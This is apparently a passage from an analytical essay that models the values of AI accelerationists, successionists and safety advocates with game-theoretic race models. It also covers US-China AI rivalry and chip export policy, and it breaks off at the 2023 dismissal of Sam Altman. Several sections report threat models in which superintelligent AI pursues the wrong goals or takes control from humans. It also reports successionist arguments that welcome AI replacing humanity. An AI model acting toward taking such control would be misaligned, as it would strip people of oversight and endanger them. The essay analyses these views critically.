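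Lloyd's theory is open to the same complaint, since her readers could attribute every puzzling sacrifice to a transcendent interest. Powell, who favours commitment problems as an explanation for war, similarly warns that the term is only a "catch-all label" if an inability to keep promises causes war in a different way every time. Several theories could also explain one of his cases once the outcome is known. In 1939 the British government grew surer of what Hitler wanted, and war became more likely as a result. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". Powell concludes that uncertainty cannot have been the basic cause of the war and suggests commitment problems instead. A reader of Lloyd might blame Hitler's ideology, and a game theorist could assign him a very high enmity.

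Even a good theory may not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A fair test of any account of AI developers would therefore need to cover many of their decisions, because one dramatic race or pause would not settle much.

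The modeller would also have to set the payoffs before making the prediction. She could estimate them from some of a person's choices and use them to predict others. Suppose that an engineer stays at a company for its mission when a rival offers her $1 million more a year, but leaves when the rival offers $3 million more. The mission is worth between $1 million and $3 million a year to the engineer. The modeller can predict that a colleague with the same values would leave for $4 million more a year, and would leave for almost any raise if the company gave up its mission. If he turned down either offer, the model would be wrong about him.

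The different kinds of preference also lead to different choices when someone offers money:

| How the person values the cause | Offer of money to abandon the cause | Offer of money to run a small risk to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large finite weight | Accepts if the sum is large enough | Accepts if the sum is large enough |
| Finite weight, but money has limited value | Refuses any sum | Accepts if the sum is large enough |
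| Threshold for risk | Refuses any sum | Accepts small risks singly, but refuses them as a package |
| Strict lexicographic preference | Refuses any sum | Refuses any sum |

None of these rows fits someone who would accept a compromise on its own but refuse it when money is added. If she values money at all, adding it improves the offer under any fixed set of payoffs. A modeller could include a penalty for the insult of being offered money, but unless the penalty was measured beforehand, this would again be fitting the numbers to the result. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people react this way.

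## What accelerationists and safety advocates put above other goods

A modeller must set an AI developer's payoffs before predicting its behaviour, and can start with what the developer has written. People who build AI, invest in it or want to stop it have published manifestos, lectures and essays about what matters most to them. These texts are weaker evidence than sacrifices would be, because anyone can write a manifesto, but they show which outcomes their writers hope for and dread.

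Accelerationists think people should build AI as fast as possible, and often see this as a moral duty. Safety advocates fear that AI could kill everyone or take control of the world away from humans. Some of them want to stop building it, and others want to build it more carefully. Successionists would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity as the next stage of intelligence. People often confuse them with accelerationists, and a few writers are both.

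### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that developed on Twitter in 2022. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its principles that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Both names are pseudonyms. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded a computer hardware company.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord base their argument on thermodynamics. They claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. In their view, life does this by copying itself, intelligence by finding new resources, and capitalism by using markets to send resources to the organizations that use them best. They argue that no government understands this process well enough to steer it, so people should have faith in it and speed it up, which they call following the "will of the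 universe".

Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that part of the movement, including Verdon, is post-humanist and expects consciousness to spread to the stars in machines. One worry is that these machines might be clever but feel nothing. They reply that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals.

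These writers rank the growth of intelligence and civilization above the survival of the human species. Their physics is a poor reason to do so, because nature may favour an outcome that people have good reason to resist. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things. The notes also offer no evidence that consciousness would help a machine compete. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. But the average rises because the less fit leave fewer descendants, and humans might be the less fit in a world of superintelligent machines.

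### Deaths that AI might prevent

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he described markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he also called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

The argument for speed is about saving lives, though its language sounds religious. TechRadar quotes Andreessen's claim that AI could fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing such AI is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) objected in a second article that he had left out the lives AI might end.

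His claim and the objection can be compared because both are about how many lives would be lost. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If AI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths, or 0.075 percent of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points.

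Andreessen's conclusion therefore needs another premise, either that the danger is tiny or that a delay would do very little to reduce it. He had defended the first premise that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. His position is close to that of Ada in the earlier example, who wanted humanity to survive and built AI because she thought the risk was small. He may be hard to persuade, since he accuses his opponents of murder, but he is not putting technology above human survival.

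### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an AI investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, argues against slowing down in openly theological terms. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant whose rise, in Christian prophecy, marks the beginning of the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes his claim that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist": the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could destroy humanity.

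Thiel had explained his reasoning to the Hoover Institution in October 2024. Two novelists of the early 1900s, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither explained convincingly how he does it. Thiel thinks he could do it through fear. Since 1945 people have known that their weapons might destroy them, so a ruler could win absolute power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising what the Bible calls "peace and safety". A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere", and nobody could escape it by moving abroad.

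In the second lecture, Thiel called this government Leviathan, after Hobbes, and said that the Antichrist would use it to gain world power. Hobbes and Thiel describe much the same bargain, in which frightened people give up their freedom to a ruler who promises to keep them alive, but Hobbes advised people to accept it.

It is harder to say whether Thiel would rather see humanity die than live under such a ruler. He told the Hoover Institution that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist" than about Armageddon, but he was advising them where to direct their attention, since the reason he gave was that nobody else was worried. He also expected a world state to fail eventually, perhaps because its AI "goes mad", so opposing it would also help people survive. He hoped for a third way that avoided both Armageddon and the Antichrist. He thought dangerous technologies were safer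 than a society without growth, which he expected to become nasty and totalitarian.

A modeller could represent the question with one number, *w*, the value of a world government that prevents extinction, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a free world with advanced AI is worth 1. Someone with a *w* of 0.2 would accept the world government once the risk of extinction in a free world passed 80 percent. Someone with a *w* of −0.5 would refuse it even if extinction were otherwise certain. Only the second person ranks freedom above human survival. Thiel has not said enough in these lectures and interviews to determine his *w*.

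Peter Thiel's answer to the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 is weak evidence of his priorities, though many people think it revealed them. Asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for a long time, then said "Yes", then "But", according to the magazine Comment. The Nation (2025) also quotes the question before it, which was about successor species and merging minds with machines, so Thiel may have been wondering whether people altered in that way would still count as human. Earlier in the conversation, which New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length, he said AI was probably about as important as the internet in the late 1990s. He wanted it because it was "the only thing we have" against economic stagnation. Someone who expects so little from AI is not knowingly risking human survival for it.

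Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, questions Thiel's sincerity, pointing out that he had opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for thirty years and that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Hobbes made the same complaint about ministers who profited from their own doctrines. Lichtenberg still accepts that Thiel may believe what he says. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, gives some support to that view. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his quarrel with the theologian Hans Küng, and it mentions AI only in a list of dangers that young people fear. An investor who only wanted to weaken AI regulation could have done so more directly.

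Whatever Thiel believes, his doctrine could make compromise harder for anyone who accepts it. An opponent who thinks an AI treaty would be too expensive may sign a cheaper one, but no redraft would satisfy someone who thinks the treaty would prepare the way for the Antichrist. Lichtenberg makes this point about regulation in general, and says that the theology closes the debate.

### Successionists

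The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or humans whom AI has augmented, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave an argument in four steps:

- No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
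- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Each step is plausible, though a treaty among the few countries able to build such systems might be enough to undermine the first. But the argument is about who will end up with power, and a person could accept all of it and still dread the outcome. Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now beings designed by other beings. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, and he is open to change because he considers the current situation "pretty bad". In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026)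 urged people to embrace this next stage with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that some outcomes would be bad, and he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An AI that killed everyone would clearly fail that test. But unlike many safety advocates, Sutton would not count it as a disaster if people gradually and peacefully lost control to machines, and he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants.

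He also differs from the accelerationists. If succession is inevitable, there is no need to hurry, and his advice is mainly about attitude, although he opposes centralized control of AI based on fear.

No published survey seems to have measured how many AI developers share his view, though anecdotes show that some people in AI do. Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with humans over digital minds. Douthat told Thiel that a number of people deeply involved in AI hoped for a successor species or a merger with machines.

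Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism is likely to spread whether or not it is true. AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable can relieve the tension. This seems a reasonable guess about people who build something they believe could kill their children. But the explanation does not show that successionists are wrong, and a critic could explain the fear of AI in a similar way, since it gives those who feel it the flattering role of saving the world. Researchers could learn more by asking a few hundred engineers to rank extinction, peaceful replacement and a world without advanced AI by preference.

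### Safety advocates who want a halt

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, helped write *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's position (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It argues that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It adds that governments could prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

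In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should ban large training runs everywhere and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He also thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty and accept that its members may have to use force to uphold it if diplomacy fails.

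This follows from ordinary arithmetic if their forecast is right, though it can sound like fanaticism. Suppose an airstrike would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people by 10 points. On average, the strike would save 400 million lives and kill 200 million people. If it lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 point, it would save 80 million and still kill 200 million. A sceptic who values every life exactly as Yudkowsky does could therefore regard the strike as monstrous.

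For safety advocates of this kind, human survival is the ideal. It may still be a transcendent interest, because Lloyd's definition concerns a person's own life, and someone could be willing to die so that humanity survives. The distinction between one's own survival and humanity's makes no difference in most decisions about AI, since an AI that killed everyone would kill the decision-maker too. It would matter in a crisis over enforcement, where a leader who put his own safety above humanity's survival might be more likely to back down if the owner of the data centre threatened to retaliate against his capital.

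### Safety advocates who build

Anthropic's leaders share much of this fear and run one of the companies that Yudkowsky would like to stop. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". It says AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

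Suppose the chance of extinction is 40 percent if only careless companies build AI, and 30 percent if a careful company joins and leads them. The careful company could instead stay out and campaign for a halt, which would remove the risk if it succeeded and leave it at 40 percent if it failed. Staying out would mean a 36 percent risk if the campaign had a 10 percent chance of success, and a 20 percent risk if it had a 50 percent chance. To minimize the risk, the company should build if the campaign's chance is below 25 percent and campaign if it is higher. Two people with the same fear and the same values could therefore disagree about whether to work at the company or protest against it, because one has more faith in governments.

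They might also disagree about how much a careful developer can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods would be lethal whoever used them, so they might put the risk at 95 percent with only careless developers and 94 percent if a careful one joined them. Campaigning for a halt would then be the better choice even if it had only a 2 percent chance of success. A third dispute is whether a new competitor makes everyone else hurry. If the careful company's arrival left the risk at 38 percent instead of 30, the break-even chance of a halt would fall from 25 to 5 percent.

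The example is too simple in one respect, because a company can both build AI and ask for a halt. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all backed calls to slow AI down in September 2026. Samrat X and Sharma suspect self-interest, but warn that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes technology leaders for claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Both claims are convenient for people who sell AI. The first can also help to fulfill itself, since each company that starts building because it expects others to build anyway gives those others more reason to expect the same. The second claim is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium".

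### How these beliefs change a race model

In the Armstrong model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and the teams know how much risk they run when they cut precautions. Safety advocates accept both assumptions, although those who want a halt would add an option in which nobody builds. Accelerationists who argue as Andreessen does would agree that extinction is the worst outcome, but they think it is much less likely. Successionists might assign a value well above 0 to some outcomes that the model counts as disasters.

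The model can represent either change. The figures below come from an extension of the model, not from Armstrong and colleagues. They assume two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's. In the original model, these teams take full precautions.

Suppose both teams think a disaster is only *k* times as likely as it really is. A small cut *ε* in safety now seems to lower each team's expected payoff by *kε*/2 instead of *ε*/2, while the extra chance of winning is as attractive as before or nearly so. In equilibrium the safety level is 2 − 1/*k*, or zero if *k* is one half or less.

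Now suppose the teams judge the probability correctly but value a disaster at *r* instead of 0. The difference in value between victory and disaster shrinks from 1 to 1 − *r*, while the difference between victory and defeat is still *e*. The teams therefore behave as if their enmity were *e*/(1 − *r*).

| What both teams believe | Safety level | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| They judge the risk correctly, and a disaster is worth 0 | 1 | 0% |
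| A disaster is 80 percent as likely as it really is | 0.75 | 25% |
| A disaster is half as likely as it really is | 0 | 100% |
| A disaster is worth a quarter as much as victory | 0.75 | 25% |
| A disaster is worth half as much as victory | 0.5 | 50% |
| A disaster is worth three quarters as much as victory | 0.25 | 75% |

Successionists in this model can act like bitter enemies without disliking anyone. At an *r* of 0.75, their effective enmity is 2, even though they value a rival's success half as much as their own. If they did not care who won, *e* would be 0 and they would take full precautions at any *r*, provided they preferred success to disaster. Sutton's wish for decentralized cooperation suggests a low *e*, so he might be a safer competitor than his views on succession imply.

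Optimism can be at least as dangerous. In the model, two teams that want humanity to survive but think the danger is half what it is drop every precaution. The result is this extreme partly because an enmity of 0.5 puts these teams right at the threshold for full precautions. With an enmity of 0.1, they would take full precautions if they thought a disaster at least a fifth as likely as it really was, but none if they thought it a sixth as likely or less. Real disagreements are much wider. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'. If the worried group is right and developers think like the sceptics, the greatest danger may come from developers with ordinary values.

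A payoff-based model can handle all of these changes, as long as the modeller does not mistake a successionist like Cora for an optimist like Ada.

### People who fit neither camp

Accelerationists and safety advocates agree on more than their disputes suggest. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, many people in AI and AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, that automation to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and superintelligence to transform the world almost at once. Thiel is an exception among those who oppose slowing AI down, because he thinks its impact will be on the scale of the early internet's.

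Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the last of these beliefs. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations can change than on what the technology can do. They classify views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take these bottlenecks. They say many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, for instance when they predict a century of progress in a few years. They want a range of defences, and they call society's resilience, its capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected. Two of them made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), objecting that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as if it were a separate species.

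Three researchers are too small a sample to show how many people think this way, but other evidence suggests that few members of the public belong to either camp. The Americans in Anthropic's survey mostly hoped for cures and worried about jobs, and people can give either answer without having a view on superintelligence.

The bottlenecks could also weaken the incentive to race. If new technology spreads slowly, the developer who comes second has time to catch up and so loses less. In the earlier example, the winner got 10, the loser got 2 and haste reduced each developer's payoff by 1, so both raced whatever the other did. If the loser got 8 instead, the advantage of racing against a cautious rival under Abraham and colleagues' rule would be 0.25 × (10 − 8), or 0.5. This is less than the 1 lost through haste, so two cautious developers would have no reason to speed up. But a government that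 thought its rival would use even a short lead to dominate it would not accept 8 as the value of losing.

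## National and civilizational aims in the contest between the United States and China

Some leaders in the United States and China describe falling behind in AI as a threat to their country's way of life, for which no share of the profits could compensate. Officials who hold this civilizational conviction may keep racing in conditions where officials who want only wealth and security would stop. But officials of the second kind also have good reasons to compete, and many of them use the same language.

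### What Americans fear losing

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On the plan's website, the White House promises that winning the race will bring "a new era of human flourishing". In the plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS annotates in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House makes a more ordinary case, that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

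Democrats have set the same goal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden saying in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. It also quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both talking of beating China at a Senate hearing. A politician can want this for the sake of jobs or the armed forces, and we can't tell which from a slogan.

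According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), company leaders Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule is a stronger version of the same idea. People whose ruler can watch and manipulate everyone might never be able to remove him, whereas a company that loses a market can try again with a better product.

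Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska appeal to Western civilization in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They complain that Silicon Valley used its talent on shopping and photo-sharing apps. They think engineers have an obligation to the country that made their success possible, and should meet it by helping to build AI weapons for the West before its enemies build their own. They connect the industry's neglect of defence to a wider loss of faith in the nation and in Western culture. Palantir sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, so Karp would profit if governments took his advice, though he may sincerely believe it.

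Leading in AI would not be enough to protect democracy, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. People whose ideal is democracy should therefore want limits on whoever wins, including the US government, and should be fairly content if Britain or Japan came first. Anyone who would hate that outcome is attached to America's position as well as to its form of government.

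### National rejuvenation

Xi Jinping's central promise is the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", meaning recovery of the standing China lost to foreign powers after the nineteenth-century Opium Wars. The Communist Party aims to complete it by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and presented this as supporting the rejuvenation. The following year Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

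China's desire to recover its standing is at least as much about independence as about coming first. It could recover that standing with the second-best AI, provided that no foreign government could cut off the supply. The Communist Party also cares about what AI teaches people at home. The translator David Cowhig (2026) writes in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* that Chinese leaders have been considering how AI might help build a country guided by Xi's thought, and he links to a text on keeping Chinese training data ideologically pure. A government with that aim might worry more about its citizens using a foreign chatbot than about another country leading in AI.

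### How much risk an official would accept

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's "Better dead than Red" warning was about officials who would risk disaster rather than fall behind. They add, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that if several powers take that risk, the result is "global Russian roulette".

The risk of disaster that the official will accept depends on his view of the rival. Suppose he values a disaster at 0, his own country's lead at 1, and a safe lead by the rival at *v*. If he holds back, the rival leads and he gets *v*. If he races and is sure to win, he gets 1 unless there is a disaster, so he will accept any risk of disaster up to 1 − *v*. If racing gives him only an even chance of winning, he will accept a risk of up to (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*).

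| How the official sees a rival's lead | *v* | Risk he accepts if he is sure to win | Risk he accepts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lost market | 0.9 | 10% | 5% |
| A serious danger to national security | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| The loss of his civilization | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |

The numbers in the second column are only illustrative, but they suggest that officials could take terrible risks without any civilizational conviction. An official who expects a stronger China to bully his country might accept a one-in-three chance of disaster. An observer could distinguish him from a believer only by seeing how each responded to a trustworthy promise that China would leave America alone. The promise would raise *v* much more for the official who fears attack than for someone who believes his country is destined to lead.

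Officials must also believe that superintelligence is dangerous before they can knowingly accept the risk. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, meaning whether such a system would pursue the goals people intended. They see one benefit in this complacency, since a government that does not take superintelligence seriously is unlikely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. The complacency could end quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

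### What China is trying to build

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for the full implementation of "AI Plus", according to People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). The programme is meant to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Good, cheap models would be enough to meet these targets without superintelligence.

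The American report *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can "monitor and steer at every level of their economy". Some Chinese scholars also worry more about whether AI is useful than about being first. Jiang Yuhao, in an article summarized in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argues that huge spending on AI has done little for productivity outside the technology industry, especially in America.

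Jiang was responding to an order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Three days earlier, the White House had said that Trump and Xi had both agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An analyst who searches official documents for "superintelligence" may now find documents about ordinary uses of AI, such as controlling traffic lights.

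The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies and researchers want AGI, while the government's known plans put adoption first. Zhu Songchun, the scholar whom People's Daily quotes praising AI Plus, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, but they cannot rule out a well-hidden programme.

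### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

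Some AI companies benefit from talk of an arms race with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on using copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America's chances against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that arms race talk has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, although they think some of the people who talk of an arms race probably believe in it.

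Talk can start a race even among people with no convictions. In the earlier example where haste reduced each developer's payoff by 3, two cautious developers had no reason to speed up, but each would race if it expected the other to. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is racing. Caution is then worth 6 − 5*q* and racing is worth 5 − 2*q*, so racing is the better choice when *q* is above one third. A lobbyist need only persuade Washington that the probability that China is racing is slightly above one third. If Beijing hears him and draws the same conclusion about Washington, both governments will race. If haste reduces the payoff by only 1, both would race whatever they expected of each other, so his lobbying would make no difference.

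Ó hÉigeartaigh argues convincingly about who tells the story of a contest between the two countries, but Beijing can also judge American aims by American policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. A Chinese planner who had never read an American speech could infer from those restrictions that Washington wanted to keep China behind.

### The test of chip exports

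Modern AI requires enormous numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. If American officials thought their civilization depended on leading in AI, they would probably be very reluctant to sell these chips to China at any price. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) took this position in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to imagine that President Truman had given the Soviet Union nuclear material. If officials mainly wanted wealth and security, they would probably keep the best chips, sell older ones when the terms were good, and adjust the terms as circumstances changed.

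In April 2025, the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within American limits. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025) reports that Lutnick linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would help American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

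The detailed rules came in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials no longer presume they will refuse a licence to sell the H200 to China. The seller must show that its exports won't delay any American customer's order. It may send China no more than half as many chips of a given model as it has sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The administration still banned direct exports of Nvidia's best line, Blackwell, as Quaggin notes in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

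A believer in American leadership could defend all this. Lutnick wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted Nvidia to take business from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. If they were right, the sales would prolong America's lead. Slotkin also wrote of "American AI dominance", so she and Lutnick may have agreed that staying ahead mattered and disagreed only about how to do it, much as Ada and Ben disagreed about risk.

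That defence does not explain why the administration also traded chips for magnets. Nor does it explain what happened in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Trump said he understood both sides. A president who thought his civilization was at stake would be unlikely to treat smuggling so lightly.

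Officials tightened the rules that month. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify the people who use their chips, and sellers need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These measures could have a large effect. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

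The timing suggests that domestic politics motivated the administration as much as strategy did. It acted just after its party lost the midterm elections and after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Both events strengthened the politicians who wanted a harder line on China. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, although Huang is one of the best-known supporters of selling advanced chips to China. Some members of Congress may well hold the conviction that Slotkin's comparison implies, but the president's conduct looks much more like bargaining.

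### Chips that China did not collect

The Chinese government's response is just as hard to reconcile with a race for superintelligence, because a government that thought the first country to superintelligence would rule the world would surely have let its companies import Nvidia's chips in large numbers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, though they were short of computing power.

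Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. This goal appeals to national pride, and it is also prudent because Washington has shown that it can stop sales overnight. But *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing decided in July 2026 to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". If officials had ranked self-reliance above everything else, they would have refused even those.

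Pride may have played a larger part in the summer of 2025. Lutnick had said on television that America should sell the Chinese enough chips that "their developers get addicted". Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reports that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that the authorities told technology companies to stop ordering the H20. Britain had fought the first Opium War partly to protect its opium sales to China, and the Party says the national humiliation that Xi promises to reverse began with that war. This is the best example in the chip dispute of the contempt that Abizadeh emphasizes, but it is not conclusive. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, and the remark gave officials a popular reason to hurry.

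Beijing reacted more calmly to the American rules of November 2026. It said they violated the trade truce, but a week later it extended its own pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so restrictions could have done real damage. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in the Straits Times, said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further.

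## Whether AI actors act on conviction at a cost

The US and Chinese governments talk about national destiny but bargain over chips, minerals and fees. AI developers and their critics also say they would give up a great deal for their beliefs, and since 2023 several have had to choose between a belief and money, position or health.

A person's conduct supports the ideological account if they lost something real, could foresee the loss, and expected no other gain that would explain the choice. Suppose an engineer forfeits $2 million in shares so that she can criticize her old employer, and expects to earn $500,000 from a book about it. Her choice shows that speaking out is worth at least $1.5 million to her, but not that she values it more than survival.

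Conviction is harder to judge in companies than in individuals, because a chief executive who turns down a contract gives up his shareholders' money as well as his own.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits all humanity, and the three who did not work there owned no shares in it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission".

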